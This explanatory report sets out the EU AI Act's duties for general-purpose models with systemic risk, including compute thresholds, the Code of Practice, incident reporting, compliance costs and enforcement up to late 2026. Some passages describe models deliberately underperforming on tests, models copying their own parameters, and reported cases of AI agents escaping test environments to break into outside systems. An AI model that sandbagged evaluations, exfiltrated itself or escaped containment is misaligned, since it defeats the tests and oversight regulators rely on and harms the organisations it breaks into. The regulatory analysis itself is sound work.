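Training Llama 3.1 405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, so a company would have to use more than 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP modifying it to meet the test, which would cost about $25 million in late 2026. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less, and the Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the test. It expects the number to grow as companies use more compute to adapt models.

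The Commission chose a relative threshold because the same amount of new training data takes more compute on a larger model. A fixed number would have caught modest changes to large models and missed substantial changes to small ones. The fallback figures do not scale with the original model's compute. For a model as large as Grok 4, a third of the original compute would be about 1.7 × 10^26 FLOP, 50 times the fallback of 3.3 × 10^24. If the original developer does not disclose its compute, a customer that modifies the model can therefore have legal duties it would not otherwise have.

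A developer that modifies an ordinary general-purpose model enough to become its provider has to document only its own changes and the data it used for them. If the original model has systemic risk, the law presumes that the modified model has high-impact capabilities too, so the developer that modified it must notify the Commission and meet all the extra duties. The Commission reasons that the original developer can't foresee how such a large modification would change the risk.

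Under the one-third rule, a modified model can also pass 10^25 FLOP without its developer having to notify the Commission. Suppose the original model took 9 × 10^24 FLOP to train and another company adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25, because the compute used to train the starting weights counts. But the modification is only 22% of the original, so the second company isn't a provider under the test and has no duty to notify. This can happen with any original model between 7.5 × 10^24 and 10^25 FLOP. The test is only indicative, so the Commission could still decide that the change was significant enough to make the modifier a provider.

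### Why the legal count would differ from Epoch's

Epoch AI's list of 33 models from mid-2025 answers a different question from the one the Act asks. The two counts would differ in several ways:

| | Epoch's list | The legal count |
|---|---|---|
| What is one model? | Releases that share a base where Epoch can tell, but o1, o3 and GPT-4o separately | All of a developer's versions from one pre-training run |
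| Which compute? | Mainly pre-training | Cumulative compute |
| Which market? | Worldwide | The EU |
| Models that predate the rules | Included | Full compliance due by August 2027 |
| Other changes | None | Successful rebuttals remove models, while designations and very large modifications add them |

If OpenAI built o1 and o3 on GPT-4o's pre-training run, the three legally count as one model and the total falls from 33 to 31. Excluding Llama 4 Behemoth, which was still unreleased, lowers it to 30. A model that its developer sells only in China would also fall outside the Act's scope, though it would stay on Epoch's list.

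A developer outside the EU can avoid the Act's duties by clearly ruling out the use and distribution of its model in the EU. If another company builds the model into a product for the EU market anyway, that company becomes the provider.

Other differences would raise the legal total. Counting cumulative compute can add models whose pre-training alone fell just short of 10^25 FLOP. The European Commission also treats internal use as placing a model on the market if the model is essential to a service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU. The legal total could include unannounced internal models that Epoch can't find. Without the developers' own records, nobody can tell whether the legal total is higher or lower than Epoch's.

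### Notifying the Commission

Recital 112 of the Act expects developers to look ahead, since they set aside the chips for a large training run in advance. In practice, the European Commission expects a developer to do the following:

1. Before the large pre-training run starts, it estimates the cumulative compute for the whole plan, including the later stages.
2. If the estimate meets the threshold, it notifies the Commission without delay, and within two weeks at most.
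3. If the estimate is lower, it keeps track of actual and expected compute during training and for the rest of the model's life. The two-week limit starts to run when the developer learns that the total will cross the threshold after all.

If the developer in the worked example had first planned no reinforcement learning, its estimate would have been 9.4 × 10^24 FLOP and it wouldn't have had to notify the Commission. Deciding later to add that stage would start the two-week notification period. The Commission should hear of a model that is clearly above the threshold from the outset months before the public does, since pre-training alone often takes about three months.

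The notification must state the estimated compute to two significant figures and explain how the developer arrived at it, including any approximations. Two figures are enough for most models, but not always for those near the threshold. The example's 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP rounds to 1.0 × 10^25, which doesn't show on its own that the model exceeds the threshold.

Developers notify the Commission through EU SEND, a secure platform for official documents, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* also lists a dedicated AI Office email address for developers that need to notify.

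The rules took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers had two weeks from that date to notify the Commission of any model with systemic risk that they intended to release later, whether they had already trained it, were still training it or were only planning it. A developer that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can designate the model as having systemic risk without a notification.

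### Contesting the presumption

A developer can argue in its notification that its model should be an exception. It bears the burden of proving that the model's specific characteristics keep it from presenting systemic risks. The European Commission requires the arguments to be well substantiated and to "manifestly" call the presumption into question.

The most direct argument is that the model's capabilities don't match those of the most advanced models. Developers should support it with benchmark results or, if the model isn't finished, with forecasts based on scaling laws. The Commission also strongly advises them to describe anything else that affects capability, such as the model's size and design, its training data, the tools it will use and how much text it can process at once.

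The Commission compares the model with the most advanced ones at the time of notification, so the standard rises as the technology improves. It also considers how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold. Both points should help a developer whose model is barely above 10^25 FLOP in late 2026, when the largest known training run has used about 50 times as much. But DeepSeek-V4-Flash achieved strong reasoning results with far less compute, so a developer could hardly rely on modest compute if its own model scored similarly well.

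A developer can also argue that its model presents no systemic risk despite having high-impact capabilities. Safeguards don't support this argument, whether they are planned or already in place. The Commission considers that a model that is safe only because of its safeguards still presents a risk that the developer must keep assessing and controlling. Once the model is classified as having systemic risk, the developer can use the same safeguards to meet its duties. The guidelines give no example of an argument that would succeed, and it is hard to think of one, because the Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities.

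The duties apply from the moment the model meets the condition, and contesting the presumption doesn't suspend them. The wait could be long, since the guidelines set no deadline for the Commission's decision. Before rejecting the developer's arguments, the Commission must send it a draft and hear its reply, and the developer can see the case file. The Commission may also consider evidence that arrives after the notification, such as test results from the finished model. This helps developers that notify on time, since they often have only forecasts at that point.

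If the Commission accepts the developer's arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the developer of its decision. The developer must notify the Commission again if the relevant facts change substantially or if it learns that the information it provided was seriously incomplete or wrong. The Commission can then reverse its decision.

### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can designate a model below the compute threshold, with or without an alert from the panel of independent scientists. Annex XIII of the Act, as adopted in 2024, lists the criteria for deciding whether the model belongs with the most advanced ones. These criteria include the model's size, data and training compute, its benchmark results, its autonomy and access to tools, and its number of users. The law presumes a high impact on the market once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access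 to the model.

The Act deals with efficient models mainly through designation. A model that learned from a much stronger one could have leading capabilities even if its training compute, as counted under the Act, is well below 10^25 FLOP. Its developer would have no duty to notify the Commission, so the AI Office or the scientific panel would have to identify the model.

When the duties begin depends on why the Commission designated the model. If the model was designated under the Annex XIII criteria, they begin when the Commission informs the developer. If the developer failed to give a required notification, they apply from the moment the model first met the condition for notification, so the developer has been in breach since then.

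Six months after an Annex XIII designation, a developer can ask the Commission to reconsider it. Article 52, in the European Commission's online text, requires the request to give objective, detailed and new reasons that have arisen since the decision. The developer could point out that newer models have far surpassed its own, for example, but it can't simply repeat its original objections. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer must wait at least another six months before asking again.

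### No public list so far

The Commission has been able to accept or reject rebuttals and designate models since 2 August 2025, but it doesn't appear to have announced any such decision or published the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52 requires. In April 2026, its page for providers explained how to submit notifications and requests for reassessment but mentioned no list, designation or successful rebuttal. Nothing on the Commission's pages about these duties supports an online report that it published a list of three models in May 2026.

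In late July, the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* announced a list of more than 180 organisations that signed a code on labelling AI-generated content, not a list of models in the upper class. The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information to developers of general-purpose models on 29 August, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. The Commission hasn't named the developers it asked about safety and security, so the requests don't reveal which models it places in the upper class.

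The Commission may have decided cases without announcing them. It treats developers' submissions as confidential, and Article 52 requires it to publish a list of models with systemic risk but not its individual decisions. It must also protect trade secrets and other confidential business information when publishing the list, so the list may contain little more than names when it appears.

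## What must a developer do once its model is classified as having systemic risk?

The developer must test the model for dangerous abilities, assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The AI Act states these duties in four short clauses, and most of the practical detail comes from a voluntary Code of Practice. Developers that don't sign the code must show the Commission that they meet the duties in another way.

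### What every developer owes

The extra duties add to four that the European Commission's *Article 53* page lists for any general-purpose model. The developer must keep technical documentation on how it trained, tested and evaluated the model, and give that documentation to the AI Office or national authorities on request. It must give companies that build products on the model enough information to understand what the model can and can't do. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including rights holders' opt-outs from data mining. It must also publish a summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

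*Annex XI* of the Act, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, requires the technical documentation to state the model's training compute, training time and energy consumption. Authorities that obtain these figures must keep them confidential. For a model with systemic risk, the documentation must also describe the developer's evaluation strategies and results in detail.

### Open-weight models

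Article 53 exempts developers from preparing the technical documentation and the information for other companies if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and publish its parameters, architecture and usage information. They still need the copyright policy and the public summary. The exemption ends once the model has systemic risk, so its developer must prepare the same documents as the developer of a closed model and meet all the extra duties.

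Some of those duties are harder to meet for an open model. The developer can't take back the copies people have downloaded, and users can remove safeguards by training the model further. The Code of Practice says that safeguards must hold up against such attacks to an appropriate degree, given how the developer distributes the model. It suggests that a developer could keep the parameters private until it has watched how people use the model. One duty becomes lighter, because the Code's measures against theft end when the parameters become public.

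### The four extra duties

Article 55(1) lists the additional duties. The law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the text with the recitals that explain it.

The developer must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The evaluation must include adversarial testing (red-teaming), and the developer must document the results. The Act's recitals emphasise testing before the model's first release.

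The developer must assess and reduce EU-level systemic risks from the model's development, release or use. This duty therefore starts before release and continues after it.

The developer must track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay", together with possible remedies. It may also need to report them to national authorities.

The developer must provide adequate cybersecurity for the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on. The Act's recitals mention accidental leaks, unauthorised releases and theft as risks.

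The article doesn't specify how much testing is enough, how much risk is acceptable or how many days a developer has to report an incident. The Code sets exact deadlines for reporting incidents but largely leaves developers to decide how much risk is acceptable.

### The Code's framework document

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) sets out these duties as ten commitments, in a chapter written by independent experts. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice.

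A signatory starts by writing a Safety and Security Framework, which explains how the company manages systemic risk across all its models. The framework, which goes to the AI Office, must define the levels of risk the company recognises and the safeguards it would need at each level. It must also estimate when the company will build a model that exceeds the highest risk level its models have reached so far, and explain the assumptions behind the estimate.

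The company must approve the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before releasing the model. It must give the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days of approval. The company must then review the framework at least once a year, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework no longer works. Each review must list any times the company failed to follow its own rules and explain why.

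### Which risks count

Every signatory must assess four named risks:

| Risk | What the developer must consider |
|---|---|
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Whether the model makes it much easier to develop, obtain or use such weapons, or makes an attack much worse |
| Loss of control | Whether people could lose the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down the model |
| Cyber offence | Whether the model enables large, sophisticated cyberattacks, for example by finding and exploiting software flaws automatically |
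| Harmful manipulation | Whether the model could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers |

The developer must also look for other systemic risks, starting from five broad categories: public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The Code's examples range from major accidents to discrimination and the concentration of power. The developer writes scenarios for how each risk it identifies could cause harm, then estimates how likely and how severe that harm would be. The estimate can be a number or a grade such as "moderate".

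The choice of four risks was controversial. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes a dispute during the drafting over whether to concentrate on extreme dangers or give equal weight to harms such as violations of fundamental rights, which may already be affecting vulnerable people. It notes that the final list hardly mentions fundamental rights except under manipulation. The broader search for risks partly answers this criticism, but it leaves developers to decide which of the other risks are systemic. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports that the Commission named threats to fundamental rights alongside the four risks when enforcement began in August 2026.

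### Setting an acceptable level of risk

For each of the four named risks, a signatory must define measurable tiers of risk based on what the model can do. They must include at least one tier that the model has not yet reached. For cyber offence, for example, a developer might set one tier at helping experts find known types of flaws and a higher one at breaking into well-defended networks without human help.

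The developer then decides whether the model's risks are acceptable, both individually and together. It must allow a safety margin, because tests can miss abilities and users may find ways around safeguards. If the risks aren't acceptable, it can't go ahead with development, release or use as planned. It must add safeguards, restrict or withdraw the model where necessary, and repeat the assessment.

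The Code sets no common limit on risk, so two companies could test equally dangerous models and reach different decisions. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’ Safety Claims*, argues that the AI Office has to enforce the rules using definitions that developers partly control, such as what "safe" means and when a developer has done enough testing. She proposes a public classification of these choices that would make them visible without dictating them. *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025) similarly argues that the Code requires tiers and thresholds but gives too little guidance on turning them into a working system.

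These criticisms are largely right about the text, although developers must justify their criteria to the AI Office. The Office has also started to limit developers' discretion. At a meeting with signatories on 17 July 2026, it discussed "marginal risk" clauses, which let a developer judge a model by how much danger it adds to what is already available. Developers may use these clauses only in exceptional circumstances and under strict evidence requirements, according to Digital Magazin's *Brüssels KI-Büro zieht rote Linien für riskante Modelle*. Without such a limit, one company's careless release could lower the standard for the others.

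### Testing by the developer and by outsiders

A test that doesn't bring out a model's full abilities makes the model look safer than it is. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice therefore requires testers to draw out those abilities at least as skilfully as the people likely to misuse the model would. Testers must also minimise the chance that the model deliberately underperforms because it has detected a test. They need enough computing power and access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards. They also need enough time, and the Code considers 20 business days appropriate for most risks and methods.

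Qualified outside evaluators must also test the model, with two exceptions. One exception lets a developer proceed without them if it searched early and found nobody suitable, for example after a public call that stayed open for 20 business days. The developer must then account for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" compared with an existing reference model. The new model must raise no materially different risk scenarios and score no higher on relevant quick benchmarks, apart from negligible differences or small gains that don't materially increase the risk. The developer must know the reference model in detail, and that model must either have been on the market before the Code came out in July 2025 or have gone through the full process itself.

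This exception could greatly reduce the work for a company whose new model was trained with barely more than 10^25 FLOP and is no more capable than the company's older models. A newcomer would benefit less because it has no earlier model and can't inspect a competitor's closed one. It might be able to use an open-weight model as the reference, but only if it knows enough about how that model was built and what safeguards the model has.

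After release, the developer must also give an adequate number of independent researchers free access to the model's most capable version and to one with minimal safeguards, unless the exception applies. It can't take legal action against researchers who follow the rules, and it normally can't delay publication of their findings by more than 30 business days.

The developer also has to monitor how people use the model. According to Digital Magazin, the AI Office explained at the July meeting that data on actual use can inform the risk assessment. Such data could reveal dangers that laboratory tests missed, such as a safeguard that fails when users combine the model with other software.

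### The report due before release

By the day of release, the developer must give the AI Office a Safety and Security Model Report. Its central part is a detailed argument for why the remaining risks are acceptable, including the safety margin and the conditions under which the argument would no longer hold. The developer must also provide:

- a description of the model, how it was trained and how it should behave, including the system prompt, the standing instructions it receives before a conversation
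- all test results relevant to systemic risk, with at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- the safeguards and security measures, with the limitations of the safeguards
- any available reports from outside evaluators
- plans for developing the model over the next six months

The random examples help the AI Office check whether a test worked, which a score alone doesn't show. For example, if a model failed a task because the software crashed, the AI Office could see the crash in the examples and question the result.

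The Code requires developers to explain their decisions in the report, but the AI Office doesn't have to approve it before the model goes on sale. A developer acting in good faith can deliver the full report up to 15 business days late if it submits an interim version with its main safety argument on time.

The developer must update the report when something seriously weakens the safety argument. If the cause is a deliberate change, such as giving the model new tools, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. If the model is among the developer's most capable, the developer must also send an update at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities haven't changed, a more capable replacement is less than a month away, or the model is similarly safe to a reference model.

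The public sees much less, because signatories publish summaries of their frameworks and model reports only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. They can also remove sensitive commercial information from these summaries.

### Protecting the model

Anyone who steals a model's parameters can run it without the developer's safeguards. The Code requires each signatory to set a Security Goal that names the attackers it intends to keep out. These must include at least insiders and outside groups without state backing. Samwald and colleagues define such a group as roughly ten experienced professionals with good attack infrastructure but no existing access to the company, who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation.

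The Code lists measures such as encrypted storage, a register of every copy of the parameters, background checks and regular attempts by the company's own testers to break in. A signatory can replace a measure with another that achieves the same objective. Under the Code, insiders include AI models themselves, so the developer must isolate a model from other systems to reduce the risk that it copies its own parameters elsewhere.

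The minimum goal doesn't clearly cover a foreign intelligence service, which could spend far more than €1 million. Developers must take "other expected threat actors" into account. For a leading model, these should include states, although the Code doesn't name them.

A model is exempt from these measures if it is less capable than at least one model whose parameters anyone can download. Stealing it would give the thief little that isn't already available. As open models improve, the exemption will cover more closed ones. However, the exemption exists only in the Code, so the Act's own duty of adequate cybersecurity still applies to exempt models.

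### Reporting incidents

The deadline for a first report depends on the harm. It runs from the day the developer learns that its model was involved or has good reason to suspect it:

| Type of incident | First report due within |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the parameters | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
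| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights | 15 days |

The first report covers what happened, who suffered harm, how the model was involved and what the developer is doing about it. The developer then sends an update at least every four weeks until it has resolved the incident. Within 60 days of resolving the incident, it sends a final report with an analysis of the causes. It must keep the records for at least five years. Reporting an incident doesn't count as an admission of wrongdoing.

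The law isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be before a developer has to report it, as Euractiv notes in *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité conformément aux règles*. In 2026, OpenAI filed a serious incident report that the Act may not have required, according to Hennis (2026), in *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed*. The same year, it filed no formal report on a security incident known as "RubyGems", as a Commission spokesperson confirmed in the Euractiv article. The AI Office knew about that incident and was in contact with the company.

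### Responsibility inside the company

Signatories must also decide who is responsible for systemic risk, and they must describe the arrangement in their frameworks. The Code distinguishes four roles:

| Role | Who would normally hold it |
|---|---|
| Overseeing how the company manages risk | A committee of the board or another independent body |
| Managing the risks from day to day | Executives in charge of research or products |
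| Supporting and monitoring that work | An executive, such as a chief risk officer, who isn't in charge of research or products |
| Checking that the system works | Internal audit, with outside auditors where appropriate |

The separation in the third row matters most, because an executive with a product to launch has a reason to play down its dangers. The company must also give these people enough staff, money, information and computing power, and must not retaliate against employees who report risks to the authorities. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (October 2026) analyses these rules and includes a detailed checklist for dividing the four roles. It focuses on this part of the commitment because companies most need clarification there.

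Smaller companies can use simpler arrangements, such as assigning oversight to one board member, and can write less detailed model reports.

### One model from plan to incident

Suppose a developer that has signed the whole Code plans a model with a training compute of 1.04 × 10^25 FLOP. It settles the plan on 4 January 2027 and releases the model on 1 September. In November it learns that criminals used the model to break into a bank's network. If it always takes the maximum time allowed, its schedule looks like this:

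| Date | Event | Document due |
|---|---|---|
| 18 January 2027 | Two weeks after the developer knew the model would cross the threshold | Notification to the Commission |
| 15 February | Four weeks after the notification | Approved Safety and Security Framework |
| 22 February | Five business days later | Unredacted framework to the AI Office |
| March to June | Training, with quick tests at stages set out in the framework | None, but the developer keeps records |
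| July and August | Full risk assessment, with outside evaluators | None until release |
| 1 September | Release | Model Report to the AI Office, public summary of the training content, technical documentation, information for companies that build on the model |
| 22 September | 15 business days after release | Full Model Report, if the developer submitted only an interim one |
| 8 November | The developer learns of the break-in | None yet |
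| 13 November | Five days later | First incident report |
| 11 December | Four weeks later, with the incident still unresolved | Updated incident report |
| 18 February 2028 | 60 days after the developer resolves the incident on 20 December | Final incident report |
| 1 March | Six months after release | Updated Model Report, if this is still one of the developer's most capable models and no exception applies |
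| 1 September | One year after release | Review of the framework |

The break-in could bring the March update forward. If it showed that the model was more dangerous than the developer had argued, the developer would have to reassess the risks and revise its report within a reasonable time. If the break-in had seriously and irreversibly disrupted the bank's operations, and those operations counted as critical infrastructure, the first incident report would have been due on 10 November.

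The developer can finish most of the paperwork while it trains the model. The tests are more likely to delay a release, because they can't be run until the model is nearly finished. If the developer starts looking for outside evaluators only when training ends, a search of 20 working days followed by 20 working days of testing would take eight weeks.

### Who signed the Code

The European Commission announced 26 early signatories to the code on 1 August 2025 (Euronews, 2025). The Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* now lists 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral AI. Some of the original companies have apparently left the list, and the page doesn't explain why.

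xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. It supported that part but called other requirements "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and described the copyright rules as an overreach, according to The Star's *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security in EU's AI* (2025). The company must therefore find its own way to show that it meets the Act's duties on transparency and copyright.

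Meta refused to sign any chapter of the Code, arguing that it restricts innovation and that Europe was "heading down the wrong path on AI". Its refusal doesn't exempt it from the Act. TechInformed noted that no Chinese company was among the first signatories, and DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai are not on the current list.

Five of the 12 developers on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list of models above 10^25 FLOP have signed the safety chapter: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Mistral AI and xAI. They made 23 of the 33 models on the list, but the developers of most of the open-weight models on it have not signed.

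### What non-signatories must show

A developer that doesn't follow the Code must demonstrate "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses. The Act doesn't define the phrase. The developer could explain how its own methods fulfil each of the four duties. The Code isn't binding, but it is the obvious standard for comparison. UGGC Avocats' *AI Act*, a law firm's guide to the Code, reports that the Commission has announced stricter controls for non-signatories.

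A developer that signs the Code mainly gains a simpler procedure and a clearer idea of what the Commission expects. Article 55 reserves the presumption of compliance for companies that follow official European standards, although UGGC Avocats attributes it to signing the Code. Until there is such a standard, developers can rely on the Code to demonstrate compliance, but the Code itself states that following it isn't conclusive proof.

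### What developers have published in 2026

On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its safety and security practices match the Code and a Californian law. The framework applies parts of the older Preparedness Framework, which remains the basis for how OpenAI manages severe risks. OpenAI says its internal practices go beyond the legal requirements.

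OpenAI also publishes system cards at major releases, which describe a model's tests and safeguards. Its *EU AI Act* page directs customers to these cards and to a website with further safety evaluations. *Advancing responsible AI across Europe*, a statement from 31 July 2026, presents this work as part of the company's adaptation to the EU rules. These publications show how OpenAI describes its system, but readers can't check whether it satisfies the Code, because the full reports go only to the AI Office.

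Anthropic gave only selected partners access to its Claude Mythos model because it can find and exploit software flaws. Mondaq's *New Era Of Compliance In The EU For Large General-purpose AI Models* points out that this closely matches a safeguard suggested in the Code, which is to release a model in stages, beginning with vetted users. Anthropic gave the risk of misuse as its reason, so the match doesn't prove that the company was following the Code.

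### What compliance costs

Nobody seems to have published a reliable estimate of what the final rules cost the developer of a model above 10^25 FLOP. The closest is *EU AI Act Compliance Cost Analysis* (2023) by The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI policy. It put the cost at 0.07% to 1.34% of the total investment in a model trained with between 10^24 and 10^26 FLOP. The analysis used the strictest duties then under discussion and, by its own account, very conservative assumptions. But it came out before the final Act and the Code, and The Future Society used the result to argue for stricter rules.

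If the final training run costs $21 million and the total investment is 4 to 10 times as much, those percentages imply a compliance cost of roughly $60,000 to $2.8 million.

The lower end of the cost range looks too small to cover what the Code now requires. If five people spent 20 business days testing for each of the four named risks, the testing would take 400 person-days, or nearly two years of one person's time. That excludes outside evaluators, computing, security and monitoring after release.

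Other cost estimates cover different duties. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) cites estimates that complying with the AI Act in general could cost up to €400,000 for some systems and models, and add up to 17% to development costs. *How to Comply With the EU's AI Act* cites an estimate by Germany's Federal Statistical Office of about $600,000 at the start and $100,000 a year for a high-risk system, a separate legal category for AI in sensitive uses such as education or credit scoring. Neither set of figures is much help in estimating the cost of testing a large model for its potential to help someone build a weapon.

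Meta and xAI object to the Code mainly because they think it slows innovation, though xAI's complaint isn't about the safety chapter. Supporters can reply that leading developers already did much of what that chapter requires. *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice* (Stelling, Yang et al., 2025) compares the safety measures in the Code's third draft with those leading AI companies had already adopted voluntarily. OpenAI, for example, has had its Preparedness Framework since 2023, so it didn't have to create a risk-management system for the EU (Infobae, *Desde las marcas de agua hasta la ciberdefensa*, 2026).

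For the largest developers, the reply is convincing about money. Even $2.8 million is about what Anthropic spent every two hours on training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026. But the Code also adds deadlines, outside testing and disclosure to a regulator, and a company can't drop these when a competitor is about to release a better model.

Compliance is a heavier burden for a newcomer just above the threshold. Testing a model for dangerous biological knowledge takes much the same work whether the training run cost $20 million or $700 million, so the smaller developer pays a larger share of its budget. It also has to build the teams and procedures that leading companies already had. The simplified rules for small companies reduce the paperwork, but the Act still requires the evaluations and security.

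## How is the Commission enforcing these duties?

By early December 2026, four months after its enforcement powers began, the European Commission had sent formal questions to about 30 AI companies. It had not opened proceedings against any developer of a general-purpose model or announced a fine. It plans to open proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic in December or January, according to unnamed sources cited in Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes*. Both companies' models broke into other organisations' computer systems during tests.

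### When the rules took effect

| Date | What changes |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2025 | The duties apply to new models, but the Commission can't yet penalise anyone |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can demand information, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines |
| 2 August 2027 | Developers must have brought models that were on the EU market before 2 August 2025 into line with the Act |

The last group includes nearly every model on Epoch AI's mid-2025 list that was on sale in the EU, such as GPT-4o, GPT-4.5, o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Opus 4, Grok-3, Llama 3.1 405B and Mistral Large 2. It also includes Grok 4, released in July 2025. GPT-5 was released five days after the cut-off. It and later models get the extra time only if their developers built them on the pre-training run of a model released before the cut-off.

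Developers have already replaced most of these models with newer ones. The extra year therefore matters mainly for open models, which remain available, and for new versions built on an old base model.

The 2026 amendment to the Act, Regulation 2026/1744, kept these dates but delayed the rules for high-risk AI systems. According to Mondaq, those rules now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit scoring, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices and toys.

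### From dialogue to fines

The Commission has six main tools, which it would normally use in this order:

1. It holds a compliance dialogue, in which the AI Office discusses a developer's practices and asks for improvements. The European Commission calls this its first tool of choice and used it throughout the year before its other powers began.
2. It sends a formal request for information. Under European Commission's *Article 91*, the request must state its purpose, a deadline and the fines for wrong or incomplete answers.
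3. It evaluates the model itself or appoints independent experts to do so.
4. It requires the developer to reduce a risk.
5. It restricts the model's availability in the EU, or has the developer withdraw or recall it.
6. It fines the developer.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August, sets the rules for evaluations and fines. For an evaluation, the Commission can ask for as much access to the model's parameters, its source code and the infrastructure it runs on as the developer's employees have. It can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't see what the evaluators are testing.

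When the Commission chooses outside experts, it must consider any contracts they had with the developer in the previous 12 months. This could narrow the choice, because there are few such specialists and the Code of Practice encourages developers to hire them too.

The Commission has to open formal proceedings only if it may impose a fine. It must then send the developer its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a written reply. The developer can see the case file, though only its outside lawyers and experts can see most of the confidential material. In urgent cases, if there is a risk of serious damage and the developer appears to have broken the law, the Commission can temporarily keep a model off the market before taking any of these steps.

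The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% figure is higher for any company with a turnover above €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €20 billion could be fined up to €600 million. For a start-up with a turnover of €50 million, the €15 million maximum would be 30% of a year's sales, but the Commission must consider the gravity and duration of the breach when it sets a fine.

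In Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026), Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects orders to correct problems to outnumber large fines in the first year, as happened under earlier EU laws on data protection and cybersecurity. He thinks an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a company more than a one-time fine.

The AI Office has further powers over products that a developer builds on its own model, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT. When it investigates such a product, it can interview people and inspect company premises, according to Mondaq. Its powers over models themselves don't include inspections.

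### Staff and scientific advisers

The AI Office added 38 people for this work, according to an Associated Press report carried by KIRO 7. If testing a model took 400 person-days, as in the earlier estimate for developers, 38 people working 220 days a year on nothing else could test roughly 20 models a year. Developers were releasing 14 to 24 models above 10^25 FLOP a year up to mid-2025, so the new staff could at best keep pace. They also have to read safety reports, follow up incidents and check training-data summaries, so the AI Office will have to choose which models to test or rely on outside experts.

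A scientific panel of 60 independent experts, appointed in June 2026, advises the AI Office. The panel can raise the alerts that can lead to designation and ask the Commission to request information from a developer. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, the panel contributed questions to the requests sent to OpenAI and Anthropic about their recent incidents. At its meeting on 23 November, the panel was still deciding what its first work on evaluations and the main risks should cover.

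### The first formal requests

The Commission first used its new powers in late August 2026. Mondaq gives the date as 29 August, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August, based on an interview with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology. There were two sets:

| | Safety requests | Training-data requests |
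|---|---|---|
| Recipients | About 10 developers of the most advanced models | About 20 companies, or more than 30 in some accounts |
| Why these companies | They build the most capable models, though the Commission left out some with which it was already in close contact | They had not published a summary of their training data or had not responded to informal questions about copyright |
| What the Commission asked | How they protect models from theft by people or by AI, how much access outside evaluators get and what happens to their advice, and how the developer monitors use after release | How they comply with EU copyright law, and a detailed summary of the training data |

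The lower numbers come from Virkkunen, as quoted in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją*. Euractiv and Mondaq report more than 30 training-data requests, while dpa's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic* (2026) gives that figure for all the requests combined. The accounts would roughly agree if 30 is the total for both sets of requests.

Virkkunen confirmed on 9 October that the recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies, which she didn't name. The Commission also sent developers guidance on how outside evaluation should work, because Virkkunen considers the models increasingly hard to assess. By early November the companies had replied to the safety requests, and the AI Office was analysing their answers.

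### Break-ins during testing

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents, which carry out long tasks without step-by-step instructions, had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face. More than 700 agents took part. On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during cybersecurity tests. A configuration error had left the supposedly isolated test environments connected to the internet.

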